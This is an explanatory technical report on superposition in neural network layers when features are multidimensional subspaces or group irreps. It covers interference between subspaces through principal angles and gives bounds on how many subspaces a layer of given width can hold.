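# Superposition of multidimensional features: capacity and interference when features are subspaces or irreducible representations

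## Superposition, multidimensional features and irreducible representations

A neural network processes its input through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of d numbers, called the activation vector, where d is the layer's width. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, describe an activation vector as a sum of features, which are properties of the input such as "this text is in French" or "this part of the picture contains a curve". In the simplest version, each feature has one direction in the d-dimensional space, and the feature's value sets how far to go along it.

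At most d directions can be mutually perpendicular in a layer of width d, and a network may well have use for more features than that. For instance, a large language model probably stores information about more minor public figures than it has neurons. In superposition, a network represents more than d features along directions that overlap. This overlap causes interference, meaning that a readout of one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction is not perpendicular to it.

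Most of the theory of superposition treats features as single directions, but some features need more than one dimension. The days of the week form a cycle, which needs a plane. The symmetries of a solid object need a space of several dimensions, because the order in which one applies them matters. The question of how such features share a layer is newer and grew out of a very small experiment.

### One direction per feature: the toy model of 2022

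Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out to show superposition in a network simple enough to inspect completely. The input x is a list of N numbers, one per feature, which the experimenters draw at random: each number is zero with probability S and otherwise lies anywhere between 0 and 1. When S is close to 1 the inputs are sparse, meaning that few features are active at once. A matrix W with d rows and N columns then squeezes the input into the layer, h = Wx, so that column Wᵢ is the direction of feature i. To get the features back, the network applies the same matrix turned on its side, adds an adjustable constant b (the bias) to each entry, and passes the result through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

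x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training adjusts W and b to bring x′ close to x, and penalizes errors more heavily on features the experimenters marked as important.

When a network of width two is trained on five features, the number it stores depends on how sparse the inputs are. On dense inputs, it gives the two most important features perpendicular directions and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stores four features as two antipodal pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, arranged in a pentagon. Without the ReLU, a network of width d keeps only the d most important features, however sparse the inputs are.

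The loss explains the difference. For the linear version it has roughly the form

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The left-hand sum is the cost of failing to store features, and the right-hand sum is the cost of interference. In a linear network the interference always eats up whatever an extra feature would gain. The ReLU changes the right-hand sum. When a single feature i is active at full strength, the interference on feature j becomes ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)², so a negative inner product costs nothing, and a negative bias can cancel a small positive one.

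A pentagon can represent five features as vectors of length 1, spaced 72° apart. With no bias and one feature active at value 1, the readout before the ReLU is 1 for that feature, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero. Removing the 0.31s requires a negative bias, which also reduces the true signal. With a bias of −0.45 and vectors stretched to a squared length of 1.45, the readout would be correct for a fully active feature but 0.28 instead of 0.5 for a half-active one. In the trained pentagons, the compromise is a slightly negative bias and somewhat longer vectors.

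When two features that are not neighbours are active together, both with value 1 and again without a bias, each reads 0.19 and the silent feature between them reads 0.62. This is a bad error because the strongest reading belongs to an absent feature. The pentagon is useful only if such inputs are rare, as they are when features are sparse. When each feature is active on 5% of inputs, the density at which Elhage and colleagues studied the pentagon most closely, about 20% of inputs contain exactly one active feature and about 2% contain two or more. At a density of 50%, the figures are 16% and 81%.

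Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, consider an even smaller case that can be solved by hand. They take two features that are each either 0 or 1, independently equal to 1 with probability p, and store them in a single dimension at +1 and −1. A ReLU readout then fails only when both features are on, and its expected squared error is 2p². Storing one feature and reading the other as zero gives an expected squared error of p, so sharing the dimension is better whenever p is below one half. The best linear readout explains exactly half of each feature's variance, however small p is, so sparsity is not enough without a nonlinear readout. Even a nonlinear readout cannot recover every input. If three features are stored in a plane along directions 120° apart, activating all three equally gives the zero vector, the same as when none is active.

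Elhage and colleagues also introduced a measure of how much of a dimension each feature gets. The fractional dimensionality of feature i is

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature perpendicular to all the others has Dᵢ = 1, and a member of an antipodal pair has ½. For the pentagon the denominator is 1 + 2(0.31)² + 2(0.81)² = 2.5, which gives 2/5. Five features at 2/5 each use up exactly the two dimensions available. In a larger run, with 400 features of equal importance and a width of 30, the values bunched at particular fractions: ½ for antipodal pairs, ⅔ for triangles, ¾ for tetrahedra, 2/5 for pentagons. The features had sorted themselves into small regular shapes, many of which sat in mutually perpendicular subspaces and so did not interfere with one another at all.

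Elhage and colleagues noticed that the fractional dimensionalities Dᵢ add up to the width d when the packing is efficient. Fred Zhang, a theorist at Berkeley, offered a reason in a comment on the web edition of their paper. For any unit vector u, feature i's share of the total squared overlap with u is (Wᵢ · u)² / Σⱼ (Wⱼ · u)². The largest value of this share over all u is the feature's leverage score, a standard quantity in numerical linear algebra, and the leverage scores add up to the rank of W, which is at most d. Dᵢ is the same share with u pointing along Wᵢ, so it cannot exceed the leverage score, and the sum of all the Dᵢ cannot exceed d. This limit is purely geometric. As Shi and colleagues point out, Dᵢ does not measure how accurately any particular readout recovers a feature.

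Elhage and colleagues were cautious about how much of this to expect in a real network. They thought the tidy shapes might be partly a quirk of their setup, and later work partly supports them. Shi and colleagues report that a toy model with a quadratic loss puts features into one large overlapping block in cases where the ReLU model forms small polytopes, and that correlated features can form clusters and cycles. Later theory also addresses the width that a given kind of readout requires. If one fixed linear map has to recover every combination of s active features, the width must grow nearly as s². Methods that solve a sparse optimisation problem for each input need a width that grows only in proportion to s, up to a logarithmic factor. The 2022 model is still the natural starting point because every later result, including those for subspaces, departs from one of its assumptions.

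### Features that need a subspace

One of those assumptions is that a feature is a single number. The 2022 paper discusses multidimensional features only in an appendix, but Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) make them the main subject of *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They define a k-dimensional feature as a function that maps a subset of the possible inputs to vectors of k numbers, and they call the feature active on that subset. For example, a function that maps each integer token to its value is a feature with k = 1, and one that maps each place name to its latitude and longitude has k = 2.

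This definition is too broad, because it counts any pair of unrelated numbers as a two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues therefore test whether the k numbers belong together by looking at how the feature's vector is distributed over the inputs on which it is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits them into two groups, a and b, whose joint distribution p satisfies at least one of two conditions.

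Under the separable condition, a and b are statistically independent:

p(a, b) = p(a) p(b)

Latitude and longitude are the authors' example. Any Gaussian cloud of points is separable too, since some rotation always makes its coordinates independent.

Under the mixture condition, the distribution falls into two parts that do not overlap, one of which has fewer dimensions than the whole:

p(a, b) = w p(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) p(a, b)

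Here w lies strictly between 0 and 1, and δ(b) means that b is fixed at zero. So only a varies on a fraction w of the active inputs, and the remaining inputs occupy a separate region. The paper's example is dog breed, with one axis for each breed, where a dog with a nonzero value on the poodle axis has a value of zero on all the others.

A feature that meets neither condition is irreducible, or statistically irreducible where the word might be confused with its older meaning in algebra. Points spread evenly around the unit circle form an irreducible feature. If the horizontal coordinate is 0.6, the vertical one must be 0.8 or −0.8, so the two are not independent, and by symmetry they remain dependent after any rotation. The mixture condition also fails, because a straight line meets a circle in at most two points and so cannot contain a positive share of the distribution.

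Engels and colleagues found circles for the days of the week inside language models, but the seven days give only seven points, not a full circle. If the days are equally common, a line through two of the points contains two sevenths of the probability. Read literally, the mixture condition therefore applies to every feature with finitely many values, which would rule out the days of the week as an irreducible feature, even though they are the example that motivates the theory.

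In practice, the paper uses two graded measures instead. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations, meaning how much the value of one reveals about the other. The mixture index is the largest share of the active inputs that fits into a thin band around a line (or, for larger k, around a flat subspace with one dimension fewer than the whole space). A good candidate for a multidimensional feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index. Irreducibility is then a matter of degree, which the paper concedes is "possibly subjective". The paper also concedes that both measures are purely statistical. A cloud of points can score well even if the network never uses it as a unit.

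With features defined this way, Engels and colleagues restate the superposition hypothesis. They call two subspaces δ-orthogonal if no unit vector in one has an inner product larger than δ, in absolute value, with a unit vector in the other. The one-dimensional hypothesis, which they paraphrase from the 2022 paper, is that the activation vector on an input t has the form

h(t) = Σᵢ vᵢ fᵢ(t)

with many more than d features fᵢ, each a single number and rarely active, and with directions vᵢ that are pairwise δ-orthogonal. The multidimensional hypothesis is

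h(t) = Σᵢ Vᵢ fᵢ(t)

where fᵢ(t) is now a vector of kᵢ numbers, Vᵢ is a matrix with d rows and kᵢ columns, the subspaces that these matrices span are pairwise δ-orthogonal, and each fᵢ is statistically irreducible. The authors also prove upper and lower bounds on how many such subspaces a layer can hold.

Both formulas are linear. Engels and colleagues say so explicitly because readers of an early draft thought they were claiming that networks store features in a nonlinear code. The weekday circle lies in a flat plane rather than on a line. Writing each Vᵢfᵢ as a sum of kᵢ contributions, one per column, translates the new hypothesis back into the old one, which is why Engels and colleagues describe theirs as the stricter of the two.

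Counting a plane as two separate directions has two problems. The choice of directions is arbitrary, because any rotated pair of axes in the plane would do as well. More seriously, the two directions are not active independently. The pentagon worked because its features were sparse and independent, so two of them were seldom active together. The two coordinates of a circle are always active on the same inputs, and their squares add up to a constant. Sparsity still holds between planes but fails within each one, so a result that assumes independent features does not automatically apply.

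Engels and colleagues claim only preliminary evidence that real networks fit the hypothesis. Their search found few interpretable multidimensional features. They could not tell whether such features are rare, whether most of them have more than two dimensions, or whether the search was too weak to find them.

### Groups, representations and irreps

Symmetry is another reason for a feature to need several dimensions, and it fixes the number of dimensions without any reference to statistics.

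Six movements bring an equilateral triangle back onto itself: doing nothing, turning it by 120° or 240°, and flipping it over any of its three axes. Doing any two in succession has the same effect as one of the six, and each can be undone, so the six movements form a group. The group is called S₃ because its movements correspond to the six ways of permuting three corners. The order of movements matters, since a 120° turn followed by a flip leaves the corners in different places from the same flip followed by the same turn. Groups in which the order never matters are called abelian, and S₃ is the smallest group that is not abelian.

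A representation of a group assigns an invertible matrix ρ(g) to each element g so that ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h). A representation is irreducible (an irrep) if its space contains no smaller subspace, apart from the zero vector, that all the matrices map to itself. Every representation of a finite group splits into irreps. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) found representation matrices inside small networks they had trained to multiply group elements.

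For example, when S₃ acts on three-dimensional space by permuting the three coordinates, the space splits into a line and a plane. The line contains the vectors whose coordinates are all equal. Permutations leave these vectors unchanged, so every group element acts on the line as the number 1, which is the trivial irrep. The plane contains the vectors whose coordinates add up to zero, and permutations keep them in the plane. The group acts there exactly as it does on the triangle, by turns and flips. A turn of 120° moves every line through the origin in the plane, so the plane is an irrep of dimension two. S₃ also has a one-dimensional irrep called the sign, which assigns 1 to the identity and the turns, and −1 to the flips. There are no others, because over the complex numbers the squares of the dimensions of a group's irreps add up to the number of its elements, and 1 + 1 + 4 = 6.

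One-dimensional irreps are not enough to distinguish all the elements of S₃, because they map every turn to 1, the same value as the identity. Let r be the turn by 120° and m a flip. Flipping, turning and flipping back gives the turn in the opposite direction, so mrm = r⁻¹. A one-dimensional representation ρ assigns a real or complex number to each element. These numbers commute and ρ(m)² = 1, so the two flips cancel, leaving ρ(r) = ρ(r)⁻¹, or ρ(r)² = 1. Three turns make a full circle, so ρ(r)³ = 1 as well, and the only number that satisfies both equations is 1.

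The same argument works for every finite group that is not abelian. If all its irreps had dimension one, every representation would split into one-dimensional pieces, so its matrices would all be diagonal in a single basis and would therefore commute. But every finite group has a representation that gives different elements different matrices, in which each element has its own axis and the group permutes the axes by multiplication. If those matrices commuted, the group would be abelian, so at least one irrep must have dimension two or more.

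Abelian groups get their planes from a different source. The cyclic group Cₙ consists of the turns of a regular polygon with n sides, and C₇ also describes moving forward through the days of the week. Over the complex numbers all its irreps have dimension one. Moving forward by one step multiplies by a number whose nth power is 1, namely e^(2πif/n) for some whole number f, the frequency. The activations of a neural network, however, are normally real numbers, and the only real numbers with an nth power of 1 are 1 itself and, for even n, −1. At every other frequency the real irrep is a plane, on which one step acts as a rotation by θ = 2πf/n, with the matrix

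[ cos θ  −sin θ ]
[ sin θ   cos θ ]

The plane is irreducible because, as Chughtai and colleagues note, the rotations turn all of it and preserve no smaller subspace. The real irreps of C₇ are one line, which is the trivial irrep, and three planes with frequencies 1, 2 and 3. Frequencies 4, 5 and 6 give the same planes rotating in the opposite direction. Over the complex numbers, each of these planes splits into two lines, but the plane of S₃ remains irreducible.

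Suppose a network stores a feature in such a space, so that changing the input by a group element g multiplies the feature's k numbers by ρ(g). If the space is an irrep, a layer with too few dimensions to spare cannot keep one direction and drop the rest without breaking the symmetry, because some g maps the kept direction at least partly into the dropped ones. The layer must therefore store all k dimensions together to preserve the symmetry. This argument does not depend on how often the feature takes each value, whereas the test of Engels and colleagues depends only on that, so the two senses of "irreducible" need not agree.

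The toy model seemed to settle several questions about directions that are open again when features are stored in blocks. The first is how many k-dimensional subspaces fit into a layer of width d if they may overlap a little. The obvious guess is the number of directions divided by k, but nothing so far justifies it. The second is how subspaces interfere. A single inner product describes the overlap of two directions, but planes can overlap in different ways. Two planes can share a line and otherwise be perpendicular, or they can be tilted so that every line in one makes the same angle with the other, and these cases may damage a readout differently. The third is whether the results for directions also hold for subspaces, including the fractional dimensionalities that add up to the width, the regular shapes, and the sparsity that makes them possible.

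## How interference between two subspaces differs from interference between two directions

Suppose two features have unit directions wᵢ and wⱼ, and only feature j is active, with value f. A linear readout of feature i then gives (wᵢ · wⱼ) f instead of zero, so a single number, wᵢ · wⱼ, determines how the two directions interfere. Its sign matters as well as its size, because the ReLU in the 2022 toy model removes negative readings. For this reason, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) treats positive inner products as the harmful ones.

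For k-dimensional features, let the columns of Vᵢ be an orthonormal basis of feature i's subspace, meaning k vectors of length 1 that are perpendicular to one another, and define Vⱼ in the same way. The value of feature j is now a vector f of k numbers, and the activation vector is Vⱼf. Reading feature i means taking an inner product with each column of Vᵢ:

VᵢᵀVⱼ f = M f

The overlap matrix M is k × k, and its entry in row a and column b is the inner product of feature i's a-th basis vector with feature j's b-th basis vector. If feature i is also active, with value g, the reading is g + Mf.

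When features are single directions, one inner product scales every value of feature j by the same factor. The matrix M between two subspaces can shrink some values more than others and change their direction, so the size and direction of the error depend on where f lies in its subspace. A favourable sign also no longer protects against interference when a feature runs around a full circle, because the feature then takes the value −f as well as f. Since M(−f) = −Mf, any overlap produces positive readings for some values.

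The same change appears in the matrix WᵀW, which *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses to describe interference in the toy model. WᵀW contains the inner products of all pairs of stored directions. When each feature has k dimensions, the matrix divides into k-by-k blocks. Each off-diagonal block is the overlap matrix between two features, and each diagonal block contains the inner products between the directions of a single feature.

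### Principal angles and two measures of overlap

The entries of M depend on the axes chosen inside each subspace, which in a plane are arbitrary, but the singular values of M are the same for any choice. The axes can always be chosen so that M is diagonal, with its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σₖ, all between 0 and 1, as the diagonal entries. The first coordinate of feature j then leaks only into the first coordinate of feature i, multiplied by σ₁, and likewise for the other coordinates.

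Each singular value is the cosine of a principal angle. The smallest principal angle is the smallest angle between any line in one subspace and any line in the other. The next is the smallest angle between two such lines that are both perpendicular to the first pair, and so on, until there are as many angles as the smaller subspace has dimensions.

The worst-case overlap δ is the largest singular value. A value of feature j causes a reading at most δ times its own length, and a value along the first axis reaches that limit. Engels and colleagues use the same δ in their definition of δ-orthogonality. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) puts the same limit on pairs of subspaces in its model of language model activations, which also includes noise. If s features are active, each with length at most t, the other s − 1 can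 shift the reading of any one of them by at most (s − 1)δt.

The average overlap, (σ₁² + … + σₖ²)/k, is the share of feature j's squared length that reaches the readout of feature i, averaged over all directions of f. In the axes that make M diagonal, the squared length of the reading is σ₁²f₁² + … + σₖ²fₖ², and when all directions are equally likely, each fₐ² averages 1/k of the squared length of f. The seven weekdays give the same average if they are equally common and evenly spaced around a circle, because their squared coordinates along any axis average half the squared length.

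*On Block Coherence of Frames* (Calderbank, Thompson and Xie, 2013) relates these quantities to distances used in subspace packing. The spectral distance between two subspaces is √(1 − δ²), so it depends only on the smallest principal angle. The squared chordal distance is k(1 − average overlap), which depends on all the principal angles.

Comparing basis vectors one pair at a time can understate the worst-case interference. Eldar, Kuppinger and Bölcskei (2009), in *Compressed Sensing of Block-Sparse Signals*, prove that δ is at most kμ if no entry of M exceeds μ in absolute value. A 2-by-2 matrix with 0.1 in every position reaches this limit, with δ = 0.2. To search for multidimensional features, Engels and colleagues sort learned directions into clusters so that directions from different clusters have a cosine similarity below a threshold T. They describe the resulting subspaces as approximately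 T-orthogonal, but the true δ could be kT, or larger if the directions within a cluster are nearly parallel, as Engels and colleagues expect.

### Two planes in three and four dimensions

Two different planes through the origin of a three-dimensional space always share a line. For example, let feature i use the first and second axes and feature j the first and third. The overlap matrix is

[ 1  0 ]
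[ 0  0 ]

and δ = 1. When feature j's value lies along the first axis, the activation vector is exactly the one that feature i would produce with that value. No readout, linear or nonlinear, can then tell which feature is active. Tilting the planes changes only the second singular value, since a shared line remains. As Calderbank and colleagues note, δ is 1 whenever d is smaller than 2k. Two directions never have this problem unless they lie on the same line.

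If feature j is the weekday circle, one of its seven points always lies within 13° of the shared line. On that day, the false reading of feature i has at least 97% of full strength.

Four dimensions have room for two perpendicular planes, but planes can also overlap, in more than one way. Suppose feature i occupies the plane spanned by the axes e₁ and e₂, and consider two possible planes for feature j. In the shared-line pair, feature j's plane is spanned by e₁ and e₃, and the cosines of the principal angles are 1 and 0. In the tilted pair, it is spanned by (e₁ + e₃)/√2 and (e₂ + e₄)/√2, and both cosines are about 0.707. The tilted planes are isoclinic, which means that their principal angles are all equal. The average overlap, measured by squared cosines, is one half in both pairs, since (1 + 0)/2 = (½ + ½)/2.

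Now let only feature j be active, with a value of length 1 at an angle θ from its first axis. The length of the false reading on feature i is |cos θ| for the shared-line pair and 0.707 for the tilted pair:

| θ | Shared-line pair | Tilted pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 0.71 |

In the shared-line pair, values near e₁ look like feature i, while values near e₃ cause almost no interference. In the tilted pair, every value causes the same moderate interference. If all angles are equally likely, the false reading is longer than 0.8 on 41% of inputs in the shared-line pair and on none in the tilted pair.

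The two pairs also differ in the direction of the error. In the shared-line pair, the false reading lies along e₁ whatever the angle of feature j. In the tilted pair, it has the same angle as feature j. If feature j were the weekday and feature i the month, each weekday in the tilted pair would therefore produce a weak false reading of the month at a different angle.

When both features are active at length 1, interference can change the angle at which feature i appears. In the tilted pair, the error has length 0.707 and can rotate the reading by at most 45°. In the shared-line pair, the error can rotate the reading by almost 90°, or cancel it completely if the two values point in opposite directions along e₁. A rotation of more than 25.7°, half the spacing between neighbouring weekdays, makes one day read as another. If all angles are equally likely, this happens more often in the tilted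 pair (about 58% of inputs) than in the shared-line pair (about 43%).

Which pair is worse therefore depends on whether one cares more about typical errors or the worst ones. The same split appears in a related signal processing problem. In *Robust Dimension Reduction, Fusion Frames, and Grassmannian Packings*, Kutyniok, Pezeshki and colleagues (2007) estimate an unknown vector from several noisy measurements, each confined to one subspace, and ask which subspaces are best when some measurements are lost. The mean squared error depends on each pair of lost subspaces only through the sum of their squared cosines. Among subspaces of equal dimension that together cover the space evenly, this error is smallest after two or more losses when every pair has the same average overlap. For the worst-case error, they cite Bodmann's result that isoclinic subspaces do best. They call the isoclinic condition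 very restrictive, although symmetry can force it on some features that are irreps.

The angles between features depend partly on the coordinates used to describe the layer's activations. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, considers a layer whose output goes into a linear map. Multiplying the activations by any invertible matrix D, and the next layer's weights by the inverse of D, leaves the network's output unchanged but can alter these angles. When Cain did this to a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the cosine similarities between activation vectors changed by 0.13 on average, while every prediction stayed the same.

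The tilted planes meet only at the origin, so a suitable invertible matrix D makes them perpendicular, and a linear readout designed for this pair could separate them perfectly. The planes in the other pair share a line, which no invertible matrix can remove. With a third plane in the same four dimensions, the layer is in superposition, and no choice of D can make all three perpendicular to one another.

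### The overlap of random subspaces

Planes in a wide layer can overlap far less than the planes in these small examples. The overlap between randomly oriented subspaces is a natural baseline.

If feature j's subspace has a random orientation in d dimensions, any unit vector u in it is equally likely to point in any direction. The squares of u's d coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/d. If the first k axes span feature i's subspace, the readout of feature i keeps the first k coordinates of u and drops the rest, so the squared length of the reading averages k/d.

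Each coordinate of the readout has an average squared error of 1/d, the same as the readout of a single direction. The readout of a k-dimensional feature has k coordinates, so its total squared error averages k/d. At width d = 1,000, the typical length of a false reading is √(1/1000), or about 0.03, for two directions, about 0.045 for two planes, and 0.1 for two ten-dimensional subspaces.

An average overlap of k/d also arises without any randomness. Calderbank and colleagues take two complete orthonormal bases of the d-dimensional space and cut each into d/k blocks of k vectors. The squared entries of all the overlap matrices between the two sets add up to d, however the bases lie. Dividing this by the (d/k)² pairs of blocks gives k²/d per pair, which is an average overlap of exactly k/d. Because this average is fixed, some pairs can overlap less only if others overlap more.

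The overlap expected by chance grows with k, so an overlap measured in a trained network means little without a comparison to random subspaces of the same dimension. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) makes this comparison for a Llama language model that reasons about cyclic concepts. It averages the cosines of the principal angles to measure how much the subspaces for the same variable, such as the output of a calculation, overlap across tasks. Around layers 16 to 20, the output subspaces overlap much more than 1,000 pairs of random 16-dimensional subspaces do. The typical cosine between two random 16-dimensional subspaces at a width of 4,096 is √(16/4096), or 1/16. The high overlap suggests that the tasks share a representation, so it does not by itself indicate harmful interference.

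The k/d result also gives a rough estimate of the interference when many features are active. Suppose s features are active, each with length 1, and their subspaces have independent random orientations. The readout of one feature picks up contributions from the s − 1 others. Their directions are unrelated, so on average their squared lengths add, giving a total of (s − 1)k/d. The squared signal is 1, so the ratio of signal to interference, in squared length, is d/((s − 1)k), or about d/(sk) when s is large.

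The product sk is the number of active coordinates, so ten active planes interfere about as much as twenty active directions. The ratio does not depend on N, the number of stored features, because inactive features add nothing to the activation vector. With six active planes at a width of 1,000, the ratio is 100, and the total interference has a typical length of 0.1. About half of its squared length is perpendicular to the true value, so the interference rotates a point on a circle by about 4°, well below the 25.7° at which one weekday would be read as another.

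This estimate is an average, and the worst case grows faster. If ten other features each cause a false reading of length 0.1 in unrelated directions, the typical total is 0.32. If all ten errors point the same way, the total is 1, which equals the length of the signal.

### When one feature is active and when both are

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) distinguish two kinds of interference that an average over inputs combines. In alternating interference, only one feature is active, and the readout must register the other as absent. In simultaneous interference, both are active, and the readout must distinguish the pair from, say, one feature at twice its normal strength.

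For example, suppose two features, each 0 or 1, are stored along unit directions with an inner product of 0.3. The reading of the first feature is 0 when neither is active, 0.3 when only the second is, 1 when only the first is, and 1.3 when both are. Subtracting 0.3 and applying a ReLU gives 0, 0, 0.7 and 1. This removes the alternating interference, but the simultaneous interference remains, because the reading of the first feature when it is active still depends on whether the second is active. Removing that too would require a readout that maps 1 and 1.3 to the same value and 0.3 to a different one, which Gurnee and colleagues consider much harder for the usual nonlinearities.

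The two kinds of interference also differ in how often they occur. If each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, exactly one is active (alternating interference) with probability 2p(1 − p), and both are active (simultaneous interference) with probability p². At p = 1%, that is about 2% of inputs against 0.01%. The benefit of storing a feature is also roughly proportional to p. As features become rarer, alternating interference therefore shrinks at about the same rate as the benefit, while simultaneous interference shrinks faster and becomes negligible by comparison. Since toy models use more superposition when features are rarer, Gurnee and colleagues conclude that simultaneous interference is the main limit on superposition. This argument is a heuristic and works best for features that are either on or off. If a feature can take small values, a weak true signal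 may look the same as interference from a strong neighbour.

For features on a circle, the two kinds of interference damage different information. All the points on the circle have the same length, so the length of the reading shows whether the feature is present, and the angle shows its value. Alternating interference produces the reading Mf when the feature is absent, which can make it look present. A threshold on length can remove this reading if it is short enough. Simultaneous interference produces the reading g + Mf, whose angle may be wrong even when the feature is clearly present. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds that interference can instead reinforce the signal when features are correlated.

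Overlap within a single feature differs from overlap between features because the coordinates of a single feature are always active together. Suppose a network writes the two coordinates x and y of a circle along unit directions with an inner product of c. Reading along the same directions gives x + cy and y + cx, with a squared error of c²(x² + y²). This error occurs whenever the feature is active, which is on a fraction p of inputs. Two independent features that are each active this often are active together on only a fraction p² of inputs. At p = 1%, simultaneous interference is therefore 100 times as frequent within a feature as between two features.

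This comparison assumes that a nonlinear readout filters out the alternating interference. With a purely linear readout, an active feature adds error to the readout of any feature it overlaps with, whether or not that other feature is active, so overlap between features also causes errors on a fraction p of inputs.

A linear readout can correct for overlap inside a feature by solving the two equations for x and y, but this can amplify interference from other features. The overlap squeezes the circle into an ellipse, and stretching it back also stretches any interference along the short axis, by a factor of 1.41 when c = 0.5. The overlap doesn't free any dimensions either, since two slanted directions take up the same plane as two perpendicular ones. A network gains room only by flattening the plane to a line, which loses part of the feature.

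A theorem by Eldar and colleagues gives the cost in terms of how many features one can recover. They consider block-sparse signals, in which few groups of coordinates are active at once but the coordinates within an active group vary freely. Let ν be the largest inner product, in absolute value, between two directions of the same feature, and let δ now be the largest singular value of any matrix of inner products between two features. In this report's notation, two standard recovery methods are certain to succeed when

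s < ½ (1 + (1 − (k − 1)ν)/δ)

For planes with δ = 0.1, the condition guarantees recovery of up to five active features if the directions inside each feature are perpendicular, but only two if ν = 0.5. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so recovery may still work with more active features.

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) argues that each group of mutually exclusive features should have its own subspace, perpendicular to the other groups' subspaces, with superposition inside each one. The paper likens each group to one multidimensional feature in the sense of Engels and colleagues.

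The weekday circle shows how both accounts can be right. We can describe it as seven features, one per day, whose directions lie in a plane and overlap heavily, with an inner product of 0.62 between neighbouring days. This overlap does little harm because only one day is active at a time, and the correct day always has the largest of the seven readings. We can also describe the circle as a single feature with two coordinates, which should be perpendicular because specifying any day requires both.

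## How many subspaces fit in a layer of a given width

A layer of width d has room for d/k perpendicular subspaces of dimension k, rounded down. Any additional subspace must overlap with some of the others, so the number that fit depends on how much overlap the network can tolerate. Let δ be the largest worst-case overlap allowed between any two subspaces.

The number of k-dimensional subspaces that fit in a layer of width d changes abruptly when the maximum allowed overlap δ is near √(k/d), the typical overlap between two random subspaces. Below this value, the number is at most quadratic in d, and often little more than d/k. When δ is a few times larger than this value, the number can grow exponentially with d.

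### A lower limit on the overlap

The projection matrix of subspace i is Pᵢ = VᵢVᵢᵀ. It keeps only the part of an activation vector that lies in the subspace. Its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, is k. The trace of PᵢPⱼ is the sum of the squared singular values of the overlap matrix, which equals k times the average overlap.

Fickus, Jasper and colleagues (2017), in *A brief introduction to equi-chordal and equi-isoclinic tight fusion frames*, give a short proof that some overlap is unavoidable. Let S be the sum of all N projection matrices. Its trace is Nk, which is also the sum of its d eigenvalues. If d numbers have a fixed sum, their squares add up to the least when the numbers are all equal, so

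tr(S²) ≥ d (Nk/d)² = N²k²/d

Multiplying out S² gives N terms tr(Pᵢ²), each equal to k, and N(N − 1) terms tr(PᵢPⱼ) for pairs of different subspaces. The pair terms therefore add up to at least N²k²/d − Nk. Dividing by N(N − 1) and by k shows that the average overlap, taken over all pairs, is at least

(Nk − d) / (d(N − 1))

A pair's squared worst-case overlap is at least its average overlap, so at least one pair has a δ² of this size or more. For k = 1 this is the Welch bound, a standard limit on how close to perpendicular N directions can be. Calderbank and colleagues trace the subspace version to Lemmens and Seidel (1973). *Constructing packings in Grassmannian manifolds via alternating projection* (Dhillon, Heath and colleagues, 2007) derives it as a limit on the distance between subspaces.

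As N grows, the lower limit rises towards k/d, the average overlap of random subspaces. A clever arrangement of very many subspaces therefore cannot have much less overlap than a random one. It can only spread the overlap more evenly across pairs and across the principal angles within each pair.

Solving for N gives a limit on the number of subspaces whenever δ² is below k/d:

N ≤ d(1 − δ²) / (k − dδ²)

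For a layer of width 128 and δ = 0.1, the limits are:

| Feature dimension k | Perpendicular subspaces | Most that can fit at δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 176 |
| 4 | 32 | 46 |
| 8 | 16 | 18 |

Tolerating this much overlap could nearly triple the number of planes, but it adds at most two eight-dimensional subspaces. The formula gives no limit for single directions, because k/d = 1/128 is smaller than δ² = 0.01.

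Iverson and O (2025) point out in *Dimension-Counting Bounds for Equi-Isoclinic Subspaces* that the lower limit depends on d and k only through the ratio d/k. Comparing subspaces with directions in a layer of width d/k is therefore better than the obvious approach of dividing the number of directions at width d by k. For example, N planes at width 128 have the same limit as N directions at width 64. A layer of width 4,096 can hold at most 176 subspaces of dimension 64 at δ = 0.1, because its ratio d/k is also 64.

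The limit on N goes to infinity as δ² approaches k/d, but a second limit, the orthoplex bound of Conway, Hardin and Sloane, still applies. Subtracting k/d times the identity from each projection matrix gives a symmetric matrix with trace zero, and such matrices form a space of dimension d(d + 1)/2 − 1. Two of these matrices have a negative inner product exactly when the average overlap of their subspaces is below k/d. A space of dimension n contains at most n + 1 vectors whose pairwise inner products are all negative, so at most d(d + 1)/2 subspaces can have all their average overlaps below k/d. At width 128, this maximum is 8,256.

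Many subspaces can fit once δ reaches √(k/d). Calderbank and colleagues constructed 2,048 planes at width 128 in which every pair is either perpendicular or has δ = 1/8, which equals √(2/128). Raising the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.125 increases the maximum number of planes from at most 176 to at least 2,048.

### Arrangements with the least possible overlap

The subspaces reach the lower limit on δ only if every inequality in its derivation is an equality. The eigenvalues of S must all be equal, so the projection matrices sum to a multiple of the identity. All pairs of subspaces must also have the same average overlap, and the principal angles within each pair must be equal. Mathematicians call such an arrangement an equi-isoclinic tight fusion frame.

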